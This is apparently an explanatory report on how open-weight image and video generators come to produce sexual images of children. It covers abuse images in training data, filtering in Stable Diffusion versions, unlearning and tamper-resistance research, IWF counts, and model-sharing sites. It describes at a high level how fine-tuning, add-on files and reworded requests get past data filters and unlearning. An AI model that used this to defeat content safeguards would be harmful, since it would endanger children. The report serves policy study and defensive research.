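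The cleaned dataset did not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in those models, and that people had probably made thousands of them from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. Shortly before LAION released the cleaned version, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An outside researcher had recently asked why it was still there, though Runway described the removal as planned. The removal did not affect copies on other people's computers. There is also no dependable way to remove what a trained model has learned from particular images. Kale and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as the gold standard, but it can be prohibitively expensive. People can deliberately get around the cheaper techniques for erasing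 a concept, and those techniques do not guarantee that the abuse images have no remaining effect.

### Did the abuse images create the ability?

To settle this question, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the abuse images, and then ask both versions to produce such material. That would be a crime, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that the abuse images were not essential.

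One reason is that there were so few abuse images. The 1,008 confirmed items were about one in 5.8 million entries, while LAION's software rated roughly one in 33 as sexual. Thiel does not claim that the abuse images drastically changed what models could do beyond their existing ability to combine sexual activity with children, but writes that their presence "likely does still exert influence". In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn likewise attributes the unusually high risk of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to both the abuse images and the mixture of adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children.

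The abuse images in the dataset may affect the children in them more than they affect the model's general ability. Some appeared up to eight times, and a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that is repeated in its training data. That risk alone justifies removing them, even if the model's general ability stays the same.

That ability probably comes mainly from concept combination, in which the model merges what it learned about nudity from adult pornography with what it learned about children from family photographs. Developers can't simply switch concept combination off, because users constantly ask for pictures unlike any in the training data, and much of these models' usefulness depends on being able to make them.

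Those family photographs are also a concern. Human Rights Watch (2024) found personal pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset and argued that training on photos of real children helps models produce convincing fakes of other children. LAION removed the links Human Rights Watch reported, but they covered only a tiny fraction of the dataset's pictures of children.

The hair-and-glasses experiment by Kale and colleagues gives an idea of how much data a model needs to combine two features that never appear together in its training pictures. From a collection of celebrity photographs, they took 4,000 pictures of people with a certain hair colour and no glasses, and between 64 and 4,000 of people with glasses and a different hair colour. They trained small models on these and counted how many of the generated pictures showed both features.

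With 750 training pictures of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the results showed a blonde person wearing glasses. With 1,000, the share was 1.5%. The combination was far more common when the researchers steered the models towards it. In a version of the experiment with black hair, 64 pictures of glasses were enough for a rate of about 9%, and 250 for 27%. The change of hair colour may account for some of the difference, but the higher figures are the better guide to deliberate misuse because they measure what a model can produce when someone steers it.

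So removing every abuse image, known or unknown, would probably not have prevented Stable Diffusion from producing new ones. The experiment is less informative about how thoroughly a developer would have to remove adult nudity, which the glasses represent. Sixty-four pictures made up about 1.6% of the experiment's training set but would be a negligible share of several billion, and Kale and colleagues leave open how the threshold changes with larger models.

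### Removing the children

If the problem is the combination of pictures of children and adult sexual material in the training data, a developer could remove one of them. Thorn and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual material, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives, using a child wearing glasses as the stand-in for an abuse image. It is the full study behind the preliminary result that Redmiles described.

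Even finding the pictures of children was difficult. The researchers compared more than twenty automated methods that examine pictures, captions or both. In a test set of about 10,000 images, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures of children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without one. The test set came from a larger collection in which about 7% of images show a child. If that share also holds for the 2.3 billion English-language entries in LAION-5B, this method would miss about ten million pictures of children.

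Next, the team trained models from scratch on two collections, one of 2.3 million general images and one of 34.3 million images with faces from an earlier LAION dataset. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on those left after filtering. They estimated that the filter left about 9,800 images of children in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger one. They then prompted the models for images of children wearing glasses and paid people to judge the results.

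The researchers measured difficulty as the smallest number of attempts that gives a person a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The filtered models required 12 attempts with the smaller collection and 9 with the larger, which means that more than one attempt in five succeeded. A program that automatically improved the requests reduced these numbers to 9 and 7. These are only a few more attempts than the unfiltered models needed, and an ordinary user could make them in minutes.

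The filter did make raters less confident that they were looking at a child, and it raised the children's apparent age to about 15 on average, from 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. That might make a model less useful to people who want images of young children, but it is little help to the pupils in the school cases, who were mostly teenagers.

The study also included a test more directly relevant to those cases. The team adapted filtered and unfiltered models to the likeness of three child actors who became famous after the collections were made, so the models were no more likely to have been trained on their photographs than on an ordinary child's. Filtering made no significant difference to how recognizable the children were or to whether they appeared to be wearing glasses. There were only five raters, all from the research group, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But the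 result makes sense, because someone who supplies photographs of a particular child also supplies much of the information that the filter removed.

The filter also had side effects. When prompted for a "mother", the filtered models produced older women, and one model was worse at generating playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures in its training data contained children. A more selective filter fixed some of these problems but caused others.

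### Removing the adult material

A nudify service gets the child's likeness from its user but relies on the model to generate the naked body, so removing adult sexual images from the training data should protect pupils more than removing images of children. Neither experiment tests this directly or involves altering an existing photograph.

Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", and it is hard to build a filter for something people cannot agree on. Even after removing about 176 million entries to make the stricter version of Re-LAION-5B, LAION claims only to have eliminated most of the sexual images. Stability AI filtered out explicit images before training Stable Diffusion 2, but researchers could still get the model to produce them.

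Much more drastic filtering does work against people who can only send requests to a model. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers removed pictures of people from the training data and then could not get it to produce any. But a model that cannot draw people is of little use to most customers, so few companies would filter this heavily.

Even if a filter is perfect, someone who has the model's weights can train it further and restore an ability that filtering removed. To show this without using pictures of children, Creţu and colleagues chose a cartoon creature that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training, so the model could not have seen it. No request they tried produced the creature. After they trained the model further, 87 out of 100 pictures showed the creature wearing glasses. Further training also brought models whose training data had been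 filtered to remove children back to almost the same success rate as unfiltered models, although the children they produced still looked about three years older.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. The conclusion about open-weight models holds for anyone able and willing to retrain them. As far as anyone knows, the pupils in the school cases did not do this, but the operator of a nudify service can retrain a model once and use it to serve every customer.

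## Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL: what filtering changed

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1, released in August 2022, on web pictures that included a lot of pornography, then removed adult images from the training data for version 2 that November. Stable Diffusion XL followed in July 2023, and its technical report gave no details about adult content in the training data. People have altered and shared all three generations, so researchers can count how often they chose each one for sexual content. They rarely used version 2 for this purpose, but it was also unpopular for other uses.

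### Open weights with a removable filter

Stability AI first shared the model with just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted then that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2's users from making images of public figures. The public release on 22 August came with a licence and a content filter.

The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), was meant to encourage open and responsible use. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users they were responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and required anyone who passed it on to include the licence.

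The filter ran by default. Boykis (2022) explains in a blog post that the software generated a picture, converted it into a numerical description of its content, and checked that description before showing the result. If the filter detected something explicit, the user got a black image. The filter made mistakes, and seems to have blacked out a picture of dolphins that Boykis wanted for another post.

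According to Stability AI, the filter was meant to remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user", and users could readily adjust it. That is a sensible way to spare people images they don't want, but it doesn't stop users from making them deliberately. Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that the company had tested the model's ability to make intimate images before releasing it.

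Stability AI (2023) later said in a statement to the US House of Representatives that it released models openly "to promote access for all" and to let developers adapt them to new uses.

### The hosted alternative

OpenAI was more cautious with DALL-E 2 that year. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes how the company started with a small group of trusted users, added others slowly and opened a beta in July. Filters checked text prompts and uploaded images, and staff and software monitored use. OpenAI also took steps to prevent photorealistic images of real people's faces. The checks on uploads and faces would have been the main obstacles for a pupil trying to misuse a classmate's photograph.

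OpenAI also filtered the training data and has published an unusually full account of how. It trained software to recognize violent and sexual images and set it to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant discarding many harmless pictures. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules.

To check that this worked, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data. When asked for explicit pictures, the copy trained on filtered data generally produced fewer. This is a much cleaner test than any comparison between versions of Stable Diffusion, because only the data differed. OpenAI's account does not give the size of the reduction.

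The filter had a side effect that Stability AI would soon encounter too. It reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%, probably in part because pictures of women on the web are more often sexualized. OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. For its next model, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to keep more pictures of women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

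OpenAI preferred to filter too much because it could always train a model on more material later, whereas removing what a model has learned is much harder. The provider of a hosted model decides what to add back, but anyone can do so once the weights are public.

### Version 1.5 and its official copy

Runway, a New York company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5, the most widely used of the early models, on Hugging Face in October 2022. The public exchange that followed between Runway and Stability AI was about ownership, not safety. Stability AI called the upload a leak of its intellectual property and asked for its removal, then withdrew the request, according to a notice by a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, in *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power.

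Stability AI has since distanced itself from version 1.5, so it matters who published it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), a spokesperson stressed that the company had neither released nor maintained the model, but Kamachee and colleagues attribute the whole first generation to Stability AI. The company did not upload version 1.5, but it paid for the training and had published version 1.4 two months earlier with the same weak safeguards.

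In December 2023, PBS reported that Thiel, who had found the abuse images in LAION-5B, wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering the older Stable Diffusion for download. Runway removed the official copy eight months later. The company said that nobody was actively maintaining the code, but IEEE Spectrum cites a count by Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, of more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in the preceding month. That made it the site's most popular image generator, even though Stability AI had released a filtered successor nearly two years earlier.

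Version 1.5 remained easy to find after the takedown. Civitai still offered it, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Volunteers put a copy back on Hugging Face within weeks, and the site has since shown 2.36 million downloads for it. That count can include repeat downloads by the same person or program, so it is not the number of users, but the model clearly remained in wide use.

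### Version 2 and the backlash

Stability AI released version 2.0 in late November 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the developers started with a subset of LAION-5B chosen for its attractive pictures, then used LAION's own software to remove adult content. Microsoft's online catalogue, which includes the later version 2.1, lists a "conservative" cut-off of 0.1, which presumably means that the developers discarded any picture the software rated more than 10% likely to be unsafe.

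Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, gave child protection as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual material.) By that reasoning, a developer had to remove one or the other, and Stability AI removed the sexual material. Mostaque described the danger of concept combination three years before Creţu and colleagues tested the effect of removing images of children instead.

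Mostaque did not expect the filter to be permanent. Critics were free to fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves, and he compared the model to a pizza base to which users could add their own toppings. The filter meant only that somebody had to do this fine-tuning before the model was much use for pornography.

The new version also had a different text encoder, the part that turns a written request into numbers the image generator can use. The old encoder came from OpenAI, which had not disclosed its training data. The new one was trained on LAION's public data and, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* points out, had therefore learned different things. Requests for a particular artist's style often stopped working, and so did many requests for celebrities. According to Fortune (2022), Mostaque said that the encoder caused these losses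 and that filtering changed only the sexual content.

Users complained about the changes. Some called the filter censorship, and one group planned to raise money for a model without restrictions. Others thought the pictures had got worse. Creative Bloq quotes a user who said the filter reacted to "every other classical painting" and so must have removed much more than pornography.

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December and admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that version 2.0's filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was good at buildings and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get decent portraits. To make version 2.1, the company loosened the filter so that it would discard fewer harmless pictures, then trained version 2.0 further on the resulting dataset. It says the looser filter still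 removed adult content.

### The count on Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations on Civitai, the most popular website for sharing models altered to produce sexual content. For each generation, they divided the number of altered models that Civitai tagged as explicit by the number of other altered models. The result for version 2 covers both 2.0 and 2.1.

The definition of this ratio needs checking, because elsewhere in the same paper "ratio" means a model's share of all explicit content divided by its share of everything else. That definition can't apply here, because all three generations have ratios below 1. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so at least one generation would need a ratio of 1 or more. The number of other altered models is therefore the explicit count divided by the ratio.

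| Generation | Explicit altered models | Ratio of explicit to other | Other altered models (calculated) | Explicit share of all (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 | 33% |
| Version 2 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 | 17% |
| XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 | 41% |

The number of explicit altered models fell from 37,075 for version 1 to 186 for version 2, a factor of about 200. The number of other altered models also fell, from about 75,700 to 930, a factor of about 80, although filtering out adult images gave people no obvious reason to stop making them. The part of the fall that is specific to sexual content is therefore a factor of about 2.5 (200 ÷ 80).

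If version 2 had attracted as many altered models as version 1, and its share of explicit models had stayed the same, about 18,800 of them would have been explicit. That is roughly half of version 1's total and far more than 186.

The same pattern appears in reverse from version 2 to XL. Explicit altered models increased about 100-fold and the others about 30-fold, so the ratio of explicit to other altered models rose by a factor of about 3.5. Most of the increase in explicit ones again came with XL's general popularity.

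Kamachee and colleagues also searched Civitai for explicit images made with each generation of the model. Three searches found a total of 128 results for version 2, at least 179,345 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for XL. The last two totals are minimums because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. These gaps are even wider, but they can't be adjusted for popularity in the same way because there is no matching count of harmless images.

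### How much of the change the filter caused

If version 2 had failed for reasons unrelated to filtering, the factor of 2.5 would be the whole effect of filtering. Some of the reasons do seem unrelated. Prompts naming artists and celebrities no longer worked well with the new encoder, and users had to learn new ways of writing prompts. Add-on files made for version 1 didn't work properly with version 2, so users who switched had to give up a growing collection of them. By then, people had also built convenient tools around the older model.

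But the filter may have driven users away too. It removed so many pictures of people that portraits got worse, even for users with no interest in pornography. Others left because they couldn't get sexual content, and fewer users meant fewer people making add-on files of any kind. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit post that calls version 2.0 "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content". The first two faults came from the encoder and the third from the filter. Another post mentions only the filter's effect, saying that people abandoned the version because it could not generate explicit material.

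The filter probably reduced explicit use of version 2 by a factor of between 2.5 and 200, though even the lower figure is not a firm minimum. A model that can depict fewer celebrities is less attractive to people who make sexual images of them, so the encoder could account for some of the change in the mix. Kamachee and colleagues call the result an association and accept that the model's design and users' preferences may have contributed.

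A filter can reduce the misuse of one model without reducing misuse overall. If people who wanted sexual images stayed with version 1.5, the filter reduced the misuse of version 2 but did not prevent many images. The millions of downloads of version 1.5 in 2024 suggest that many did stay. The filter might have prevented many more images if Stability AI had applied it in August 2022, before an unfiltered open-weight model of similar quality was available, but nobody can test that now.

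The comparison is an even weaker guide to images of minors. Kamachee and colleagues counted adult content because looking for abuse images would be unlawful, and assumed that models popular for adult content would also be popular for abuse images. Much of what they counted may show invented adults or cartoon characters. They note that some altered models specialize in cartoons. They saw no such tendency in the video models they studied, but they report no equivalent check for Stable Diffusion. Their count also leaves out models that people use privately or inside nudify services. IEEE Spectrum says that many of those services rely on open-source image generators, "likely including Stable Diffusion", but does not say which version.

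### What the filtered models could still produce

Testing the models directly avoids the problem of popularity, because researchers give each version the same requests. Several teams have used a public collection of 4,703 requests that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, though many do not mention nudity. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), an automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 of version 1.4's images, or 17%. That figure seems about right, because three experts who labeled version 1.4's pictures for the same requests found nudity in 15.5% (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025).

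In the first of these studies, version 2.0 could still produce nudity despite its strict filter. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) tested version 2.1, which had a looser filter. The detector found 809 exposed body parts in version 1.4's pictures and 555 in version 2.1's, a fall of 31%. Excluding armpits, bellies and feet, the count fell from 385 to 210, or 45%. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also found that version 2.1 still generated nudity, and concluded that simple dataset filtering is not enough to remove it.

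The detector found somewhat less than twice as much nudity in version 1.4's pictures as in version 2.1's, which is much closer to the factor of 2.5 on Civitai than to the factor of 200. But the detector and Civitai figures measure different things, because these requests mostly test whether a model produces nudity that nobody explicitly asked for, while the makers of altered models are trying to get it. A filtered model might do much worse for them at first and then catch up after further training. None of these tests involved altering a photograph of a clothed person, even though version 2.0 came with a companion model for redrawing parts of existing pictures.

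### What Stability AI says it does now

Stability AI's *Stable Safety* says that the company applies "robust filters on training data" in the versions of Stable Diffusion that it developed alone. This excludes the first generation, which it developed with others, but presumably includes XL. Kamachee and colleagues disagree, writing that the company "appears to have reverted" to training on sexual content with XL.

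They base this on how people used XL, since its technical report does not describe the filtering. That evidence can't show whether XL learned from adult images or had a loose filter like version 2.1's, with users adding the rest through fine-tuning. If Stability AI did filter XL's data thoroughly, then the model with the highest explicit share was a filtered one, and the comparison is an argument against relying on filters. The company could resolve this by publishing the filter cut-off it used and the share of images it removed.

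NPR reports that a lawsuit against Stability AI alleges the company could have restricted its newer models but chose not to. Stability AI did not respond to a request for comment.

Stability AI made its formal commitments on child safety after it had released all three generations. In April 2024, it and nine other companies signed the Safety by Design principles drawn up by Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Signatories promised to address risks to children when they develop, release and maintain models, and to limit the distribution of models that produce abuse material. Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff told IEEE Spectrum that companies would have to report on their progress. Stability AI also says it uses the Internet Watch Foundation's fingerprints of known abuse images, checks requests and results on its hosted services, and publishes an annual transparency report.

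There is little independent evidence on whether Stability AI has kept these promises. In December 2023, a representative said the company knew of no confirmed abuse images on its platform and would report any to the authorities, according to an article archived in the AI Incident Database. But that statement covers only the company's own services, not downloaded models.

Kamachee and colleagues looked for safeguards in the technical reports on two Stability AI video models, one of them released in 2025, after the company signed the principles. Neither report mentions filtering adult content from the training data or testing whether the model can produce it. Both models' licences prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery. Stability AI may have done more than it reported, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

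## Open-weight video models and the argument that safeguards come too late

Stability AI's two video models are among the video generators whose developers have published the weights. Some of these generators can turn a single photograph into a video, and nudify services now offer this too. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes apps and bots that used to alter still pictures and can now make a sexual video of anyone whose photograph is publicly available. In 2022 a few open-weight image models became the basis for most sexual deepfakes, and something similar has happened with video.

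### A few model families

In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They grouped the models into ten families, each made up of one developer's model with all its versions and altered copies. Then they counted search results for each family on Civitai, on a site that archives Civitai's models and content, and in six Reddit forums, three for explicit content and three for other AI art. They had looked at more than fifty sites and chat groups, but most did not allow such a count.

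Kamachee and colleagues identify four of the ten families as disproportionately used for explicit content. The published shares for those four add up to the following totals.

| What the researchers counted | Four families' share of explicit results | Their share of other results |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit search results | 92% | 59% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 91% | 76% |
| Videos on Civitai (three of the four families) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

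Explicit use is concentrated in a few model families, but so is all other use, especially on Civitai. The gap between the two columns is large only for Reddit. Any one of these families could be over-represented in explicit results on one site and under-represented on another. The counts are therefore good evidence that most explicit variants are built on a few developers' models, but weaker evidence that those models are unusually suited to explicit use.

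Search results are also a poor measure of use, since a post complaining about a model counts as much as one recommending it. For comparison, the researchers counted Reddit results for xAI's hosted video generator, which the company had deliberately set up to allow explicit videos. The generator had a larger share of the results in the ordinary forums than in the explicit ones. The researchers collected those figures in November 2025, weeks before users began mass-producing sexualized pictures of real people with Grok's image editor, so a smaller share in the explicit forums did not rule out abuse.

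### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), published two months earlier, reported 3,440 videos and an increase of 26,362%, so both percentages are in circulation.

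Half-yearly figures are more useful. The IWF (2025) had already published counts for the first half of each year, and subtracting them from the annual totals gives the counts for the second half.

| Period | AI-generated abuse videos |
|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 2 |
| July–December 2024 | 11 (calculated) |
| January–June 2025 | 1,286 |
| July–December 2025 | about 2,157 (calculated) |

Almost all of the proportional growth came between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. The count then rose by about two thirds in the next six months. The timing fits the IWF's suggestion that the release of several open-weight video models in 2025 contributed to the rise. But the IWF warns that its total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them.

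Some of the new videos probably replaced still images. The IWF's count of all AI-generated abuse images and videos rose by only 14% in 2025, according to Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026). The two-year total of 15,036 implies roughly 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. About 4,600 of the 8,029 items in 2025 were stills, so the number of stills fell by about a third. The IWF's analysts say they have seen makers move from stills to video, though the organization does not record this.

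AI-generated videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The true share may be higher, because analysts label a video as AI-made only if it contains obvious mistakes, the victim says it is fake, or the creator has left information about how AI was used. Obvious mistakes are becoming rarer as the technology improves.

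The IWF's main figure for 2026, a half-year total already higher than that for all of 2025, counts images, so it cannot be added to the series on videos. That series also cannot show what is happening in schools. Nearly two thirds of the 2025 videos were in the IWF's most severe category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos, and many showed children whom analysts already knew as victims of earlier abuse.

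### What the developers disclosed

To find out what safeguards the ten video models had, Kamachee and colleagues read the models' technical reports and licences and wrote to the developers. The table shows how many models had each safeguard.

| Measure | Mentioned in published documents | Mentioned only by email |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering explicit images or videos out of the training data | 1 of 10 | 1 |
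| Training the finished model to resist explicit use | 0 | 0 |
| Testing whether the model can produce explicit material | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| Repeating such tests after further training | 0 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Banning non-consensual intimate imagery in the licence | 5 of 10 | 0 |

The developers of four of the ten models published nothing about any of these measures. The most common measure, a licence ban, was probably also the weakest. Only one model's developers mentioned filtering, in a single sentence with no threshold or other detail, and explicit variants of that model are still common. Only the chipmaker Nvidia described tests for sexual content and CSAM at any length, for its Cosmos model.

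Only the makers of CogVideoX replied to the researchers. They wrote briefly that they had filtered explicit data and tested the model for explicit output, but did not explain how. Neither measure appears in the documents the researchers reviewed, so a developer may do more than it publishes. The researchers also read only English-language documents, although some of the developers are based in non-English-speaking countries. Still, all of the developers could have corrected the record with a short reply.

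Developers have little incentive to describe their filters, because a description gives critics something to examine. Kamachee and colleagues expect developers to stay silent unless regulators or the public push for more disclosure.

The lack of tests after further training matters most for open-weight models, because much of the misuse involves altered copies. A model might refuse or fail every explicit request at release and still produce the same material after someone retrains it. To measure that risk, a developer has to retrain its own model as a misuser would and test the result, as some developers of other open-weight models already do.

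Staged release could reveal similar problems. The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, perhaps letting customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers, and watches what they try to do. It can then fix weaknesses before publishing the weights. This takes money and staff, so it is harder for a university group than for a large company.

### Models that resist retraining

Further training can undo a data filter, so researchers are trying to build models that people can retrain for harmless purposes but not for sexual ones.

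Much of this work starts with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose a particular ability. Kamachee and colleagues describe most current methods as brittle. Carefully worded requests or a small amount of further training can partly get around them, which suggests that much of the ability remained in the weights.

Newer methods try to make the loss of an ability last. Broadly, the developer imitates an attacker by retraining a copy of the model on the unwanted material, then adjusts the original so that the ability comes back more slowly. A more drastic version, the "self-destructing" model, gets worse at everything if someone trains it for a forbidden task, which leaves the attacker with a model not worth using.

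Safeguards have improved somewhat. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues that withstood up to 2,500 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of further training on explicit images, while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. This would considerably hinder a casual user, but someone more determined can train for longer or in a different way. One such person can defeat the safeguard for everybody by sharing the altered model. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 altered models on offer in a single dark web forum.

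Kale and colleagues identify several gaps in this research. Few defences protect against add-on files, which are the easiest way to alter a model. Researchers have also barely explored how to stop someone from training a model on children and adult sexual content together while still allowing each separately. Many of the methods also require examples of the content a developer wants to block, which would be illegal in the case of abuse images.

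That legal obstacle may matter less for the school cases than for other kinds of abuse. A nudify service needs its model only to generate the naked body, and developers can lawfully use adult sexual images to build and test a defence against that. Kamachee and colleagues say the same techniques apply equally to video, but researchers have so far tested them mostly on image models.

### Is it too late?

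Kamachee and colleagues call the main objection to new safeguards the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Capable video models with weak safeguards are already on people's computers, and nobody can recall them. A developer that filters its next model pays for the work and annoys some customers, while people who want abusive videos keep using an old model or switch to a less careful competitor's. The history of Stable Diffusion partly supports this argument, since many users stayed with version 1.5 after a filtered successor came out.

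The reply is that a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping everyone. Many of the people who make these images are teenagers with few technical skills, and some would give up if it took more than an app and a few minutes. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy, where a determined person can always find a free copy. They cite a 2023 study by Smith, which concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. Another study, by Danaher and colleagues in 2017, found that people shifted towards legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower.

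The comparison is most convincing for search engines, app stores and advertising. Both studies looked at what happens when something that already exists becomes harder to find, and pupils seem to find nudify apps much as people find free films. About half of the small group of makers in Thorn's survey had used a search engine.

The argument is less convincing for safeguards inside a model, because the operator of a nudify service, not the pupil, has to overcome them. An operator with paying customers can treat some extra training as a business expense. A filter or a tamper-resistant model would therefore help pupils only if it made nudify services scarcer, worse or more expensive. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

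People who give up on piracy can buy the film instead, and Smith's sales figures measure that choice, but a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. Some teenagers would drop the idea and others would try harder, and the piracy studies don't show in what proportions. Even a good estimate of how many makers gave up would not show how many fewer victims there were, because one persistent maker can target dozens of pupils, as in Lancaster.

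A better answer to the objection, at least for video, is that people have less reason to keep using an unsafeguarded model when a much better one comes out. The first fully synthetic abuse video that IWF analysts found, in 2024, looked more like a choppy series of photographs than a video. By 2025 they were seeing photorealistic ones. As long as quality improves this quickly, a safeguard in a new model affects everyone who wants to upgrade.

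This advantage will not last, because users can stop upgrading once an unsafeguarded model is good enough for what they want, as many users of still-image models seem to have done. The IWF's descriptions of the 2025 videos suggest that some makers have already reached that point. Safeguards in future models could still make longer or more elaborate videos harder to produce, but they would do less to protect a pupil whose classmate wants only a short clip.

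Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early releases shape what comes later, because people build tools and communities around them. This is a strong reason to safeguard the first capable model of a new kind, but it also suggests that safeguards in its successors will achieve less. A single company can also undo much of what other companies' safeguards have achieved by publishing a good model without them.

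### The case for open weights

None of this justifies banning open-weight models, and Kamachee and colleagues do not argue for a ban. They think powerful open-weight models are probably inevitable and have real benefits. Publishing weights spreads control of an important technology beyond a few companies and lets outsiders study how models work and how to make them safer. Research on tamper resistance, for example, depends on having weights to retrain.

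The safeguards also restrict lawful users. Adults may want to make explicit images of themselves or other consenting adults, and in some countries the law may protect this as free expression. A model needs much the same abilities to make consensual images as abusive ones, so a safeguard that reliably blocks abusive images will tend to block consensual ones too. Heavy filtering can also make a model worse at depicting people in general, which was one of the complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.

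These drawbacks are a reason to be careful about how much material a developer filters out, but they don't apply to every measure. A developer could publish its filter's threshold, or test its model after further training and report the results, without taking anything away from lawful users. None of the ten models came with a published threshold or results from such a test.

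## Civitai and Hugging Face: hosting altered models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the websites that host altered copies are the next companies that can limit its misuse. Civitai and Hugging Face are two of the largest. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people and deleted tens of thousands of these models. Within two months, more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face.

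### What the platforms offer

Hugging Face is a general library for AI. When Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt studied it for *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), it held more than 1.2 million models, about 50,000 of them for generating images from text. Civitai specializes in image generation and works much like a social network. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), users can rate, like and comment on models there, and some users preferred it to Hugging Face because they could see at a glance what each model did.

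Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on about 231,000 models on Civitai for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, and 96% were add-on files. To depict a particular person, someone trains an add-on on photographs of that person. Hawkins and colleagues found that some makers had used as few as 20 photographs. Anyone who downloads the file can then make new pictures of that person from a written request, without finding a photograph or training anything. Users can also train add-ons through Civitai itself, and Kamachee and colleagues cite the company's own figure of 446,000 trained in 2024.

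These add-on files are harder to moderate than pictures. A moderator can look at a picture, or software can compare it with known abuse images, but a moderator can't tell what an add-on file produces by reading the numbers in it. The moderator can go by the name, description and preview pictures, which the uploader supplies, or run the file and see what it produces. If the file might be for making abuse images, running it could be a crime.

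A model file also has no fixed content. Mai and colleagues contrast a model with a zip file, which always unpacks to the same picture. The same add-on can help make a harmless portrait, a political satire or a sexual image, depending on the request and the base model. The platform therefore has to judge how people are likely to use the file. A mistake can do extensive harm because one file can produce any number of pictures.

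### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had labeled as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439, downloaded a total of 14.9 million times since November 2022. An initial check suggested that nearly all models with this label were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of real people. The widely cited figure of about 35,000 comes from this count. It covers only one platform and depends on uploaders labeling their files correctly, but it is probably about right for Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic used a different label and found 33,804 add-ons made to replicate real people, about 15% of all add-ons on the site.

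The number of people depicted is much smaller, because many have several models. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the person each file depicted, kept the answers on which the three sufficiently agreed, and merged the duplicates, which left 8,243 people. The method can identify only people with a public record, so it misses private individuals, including almost all school pupils.

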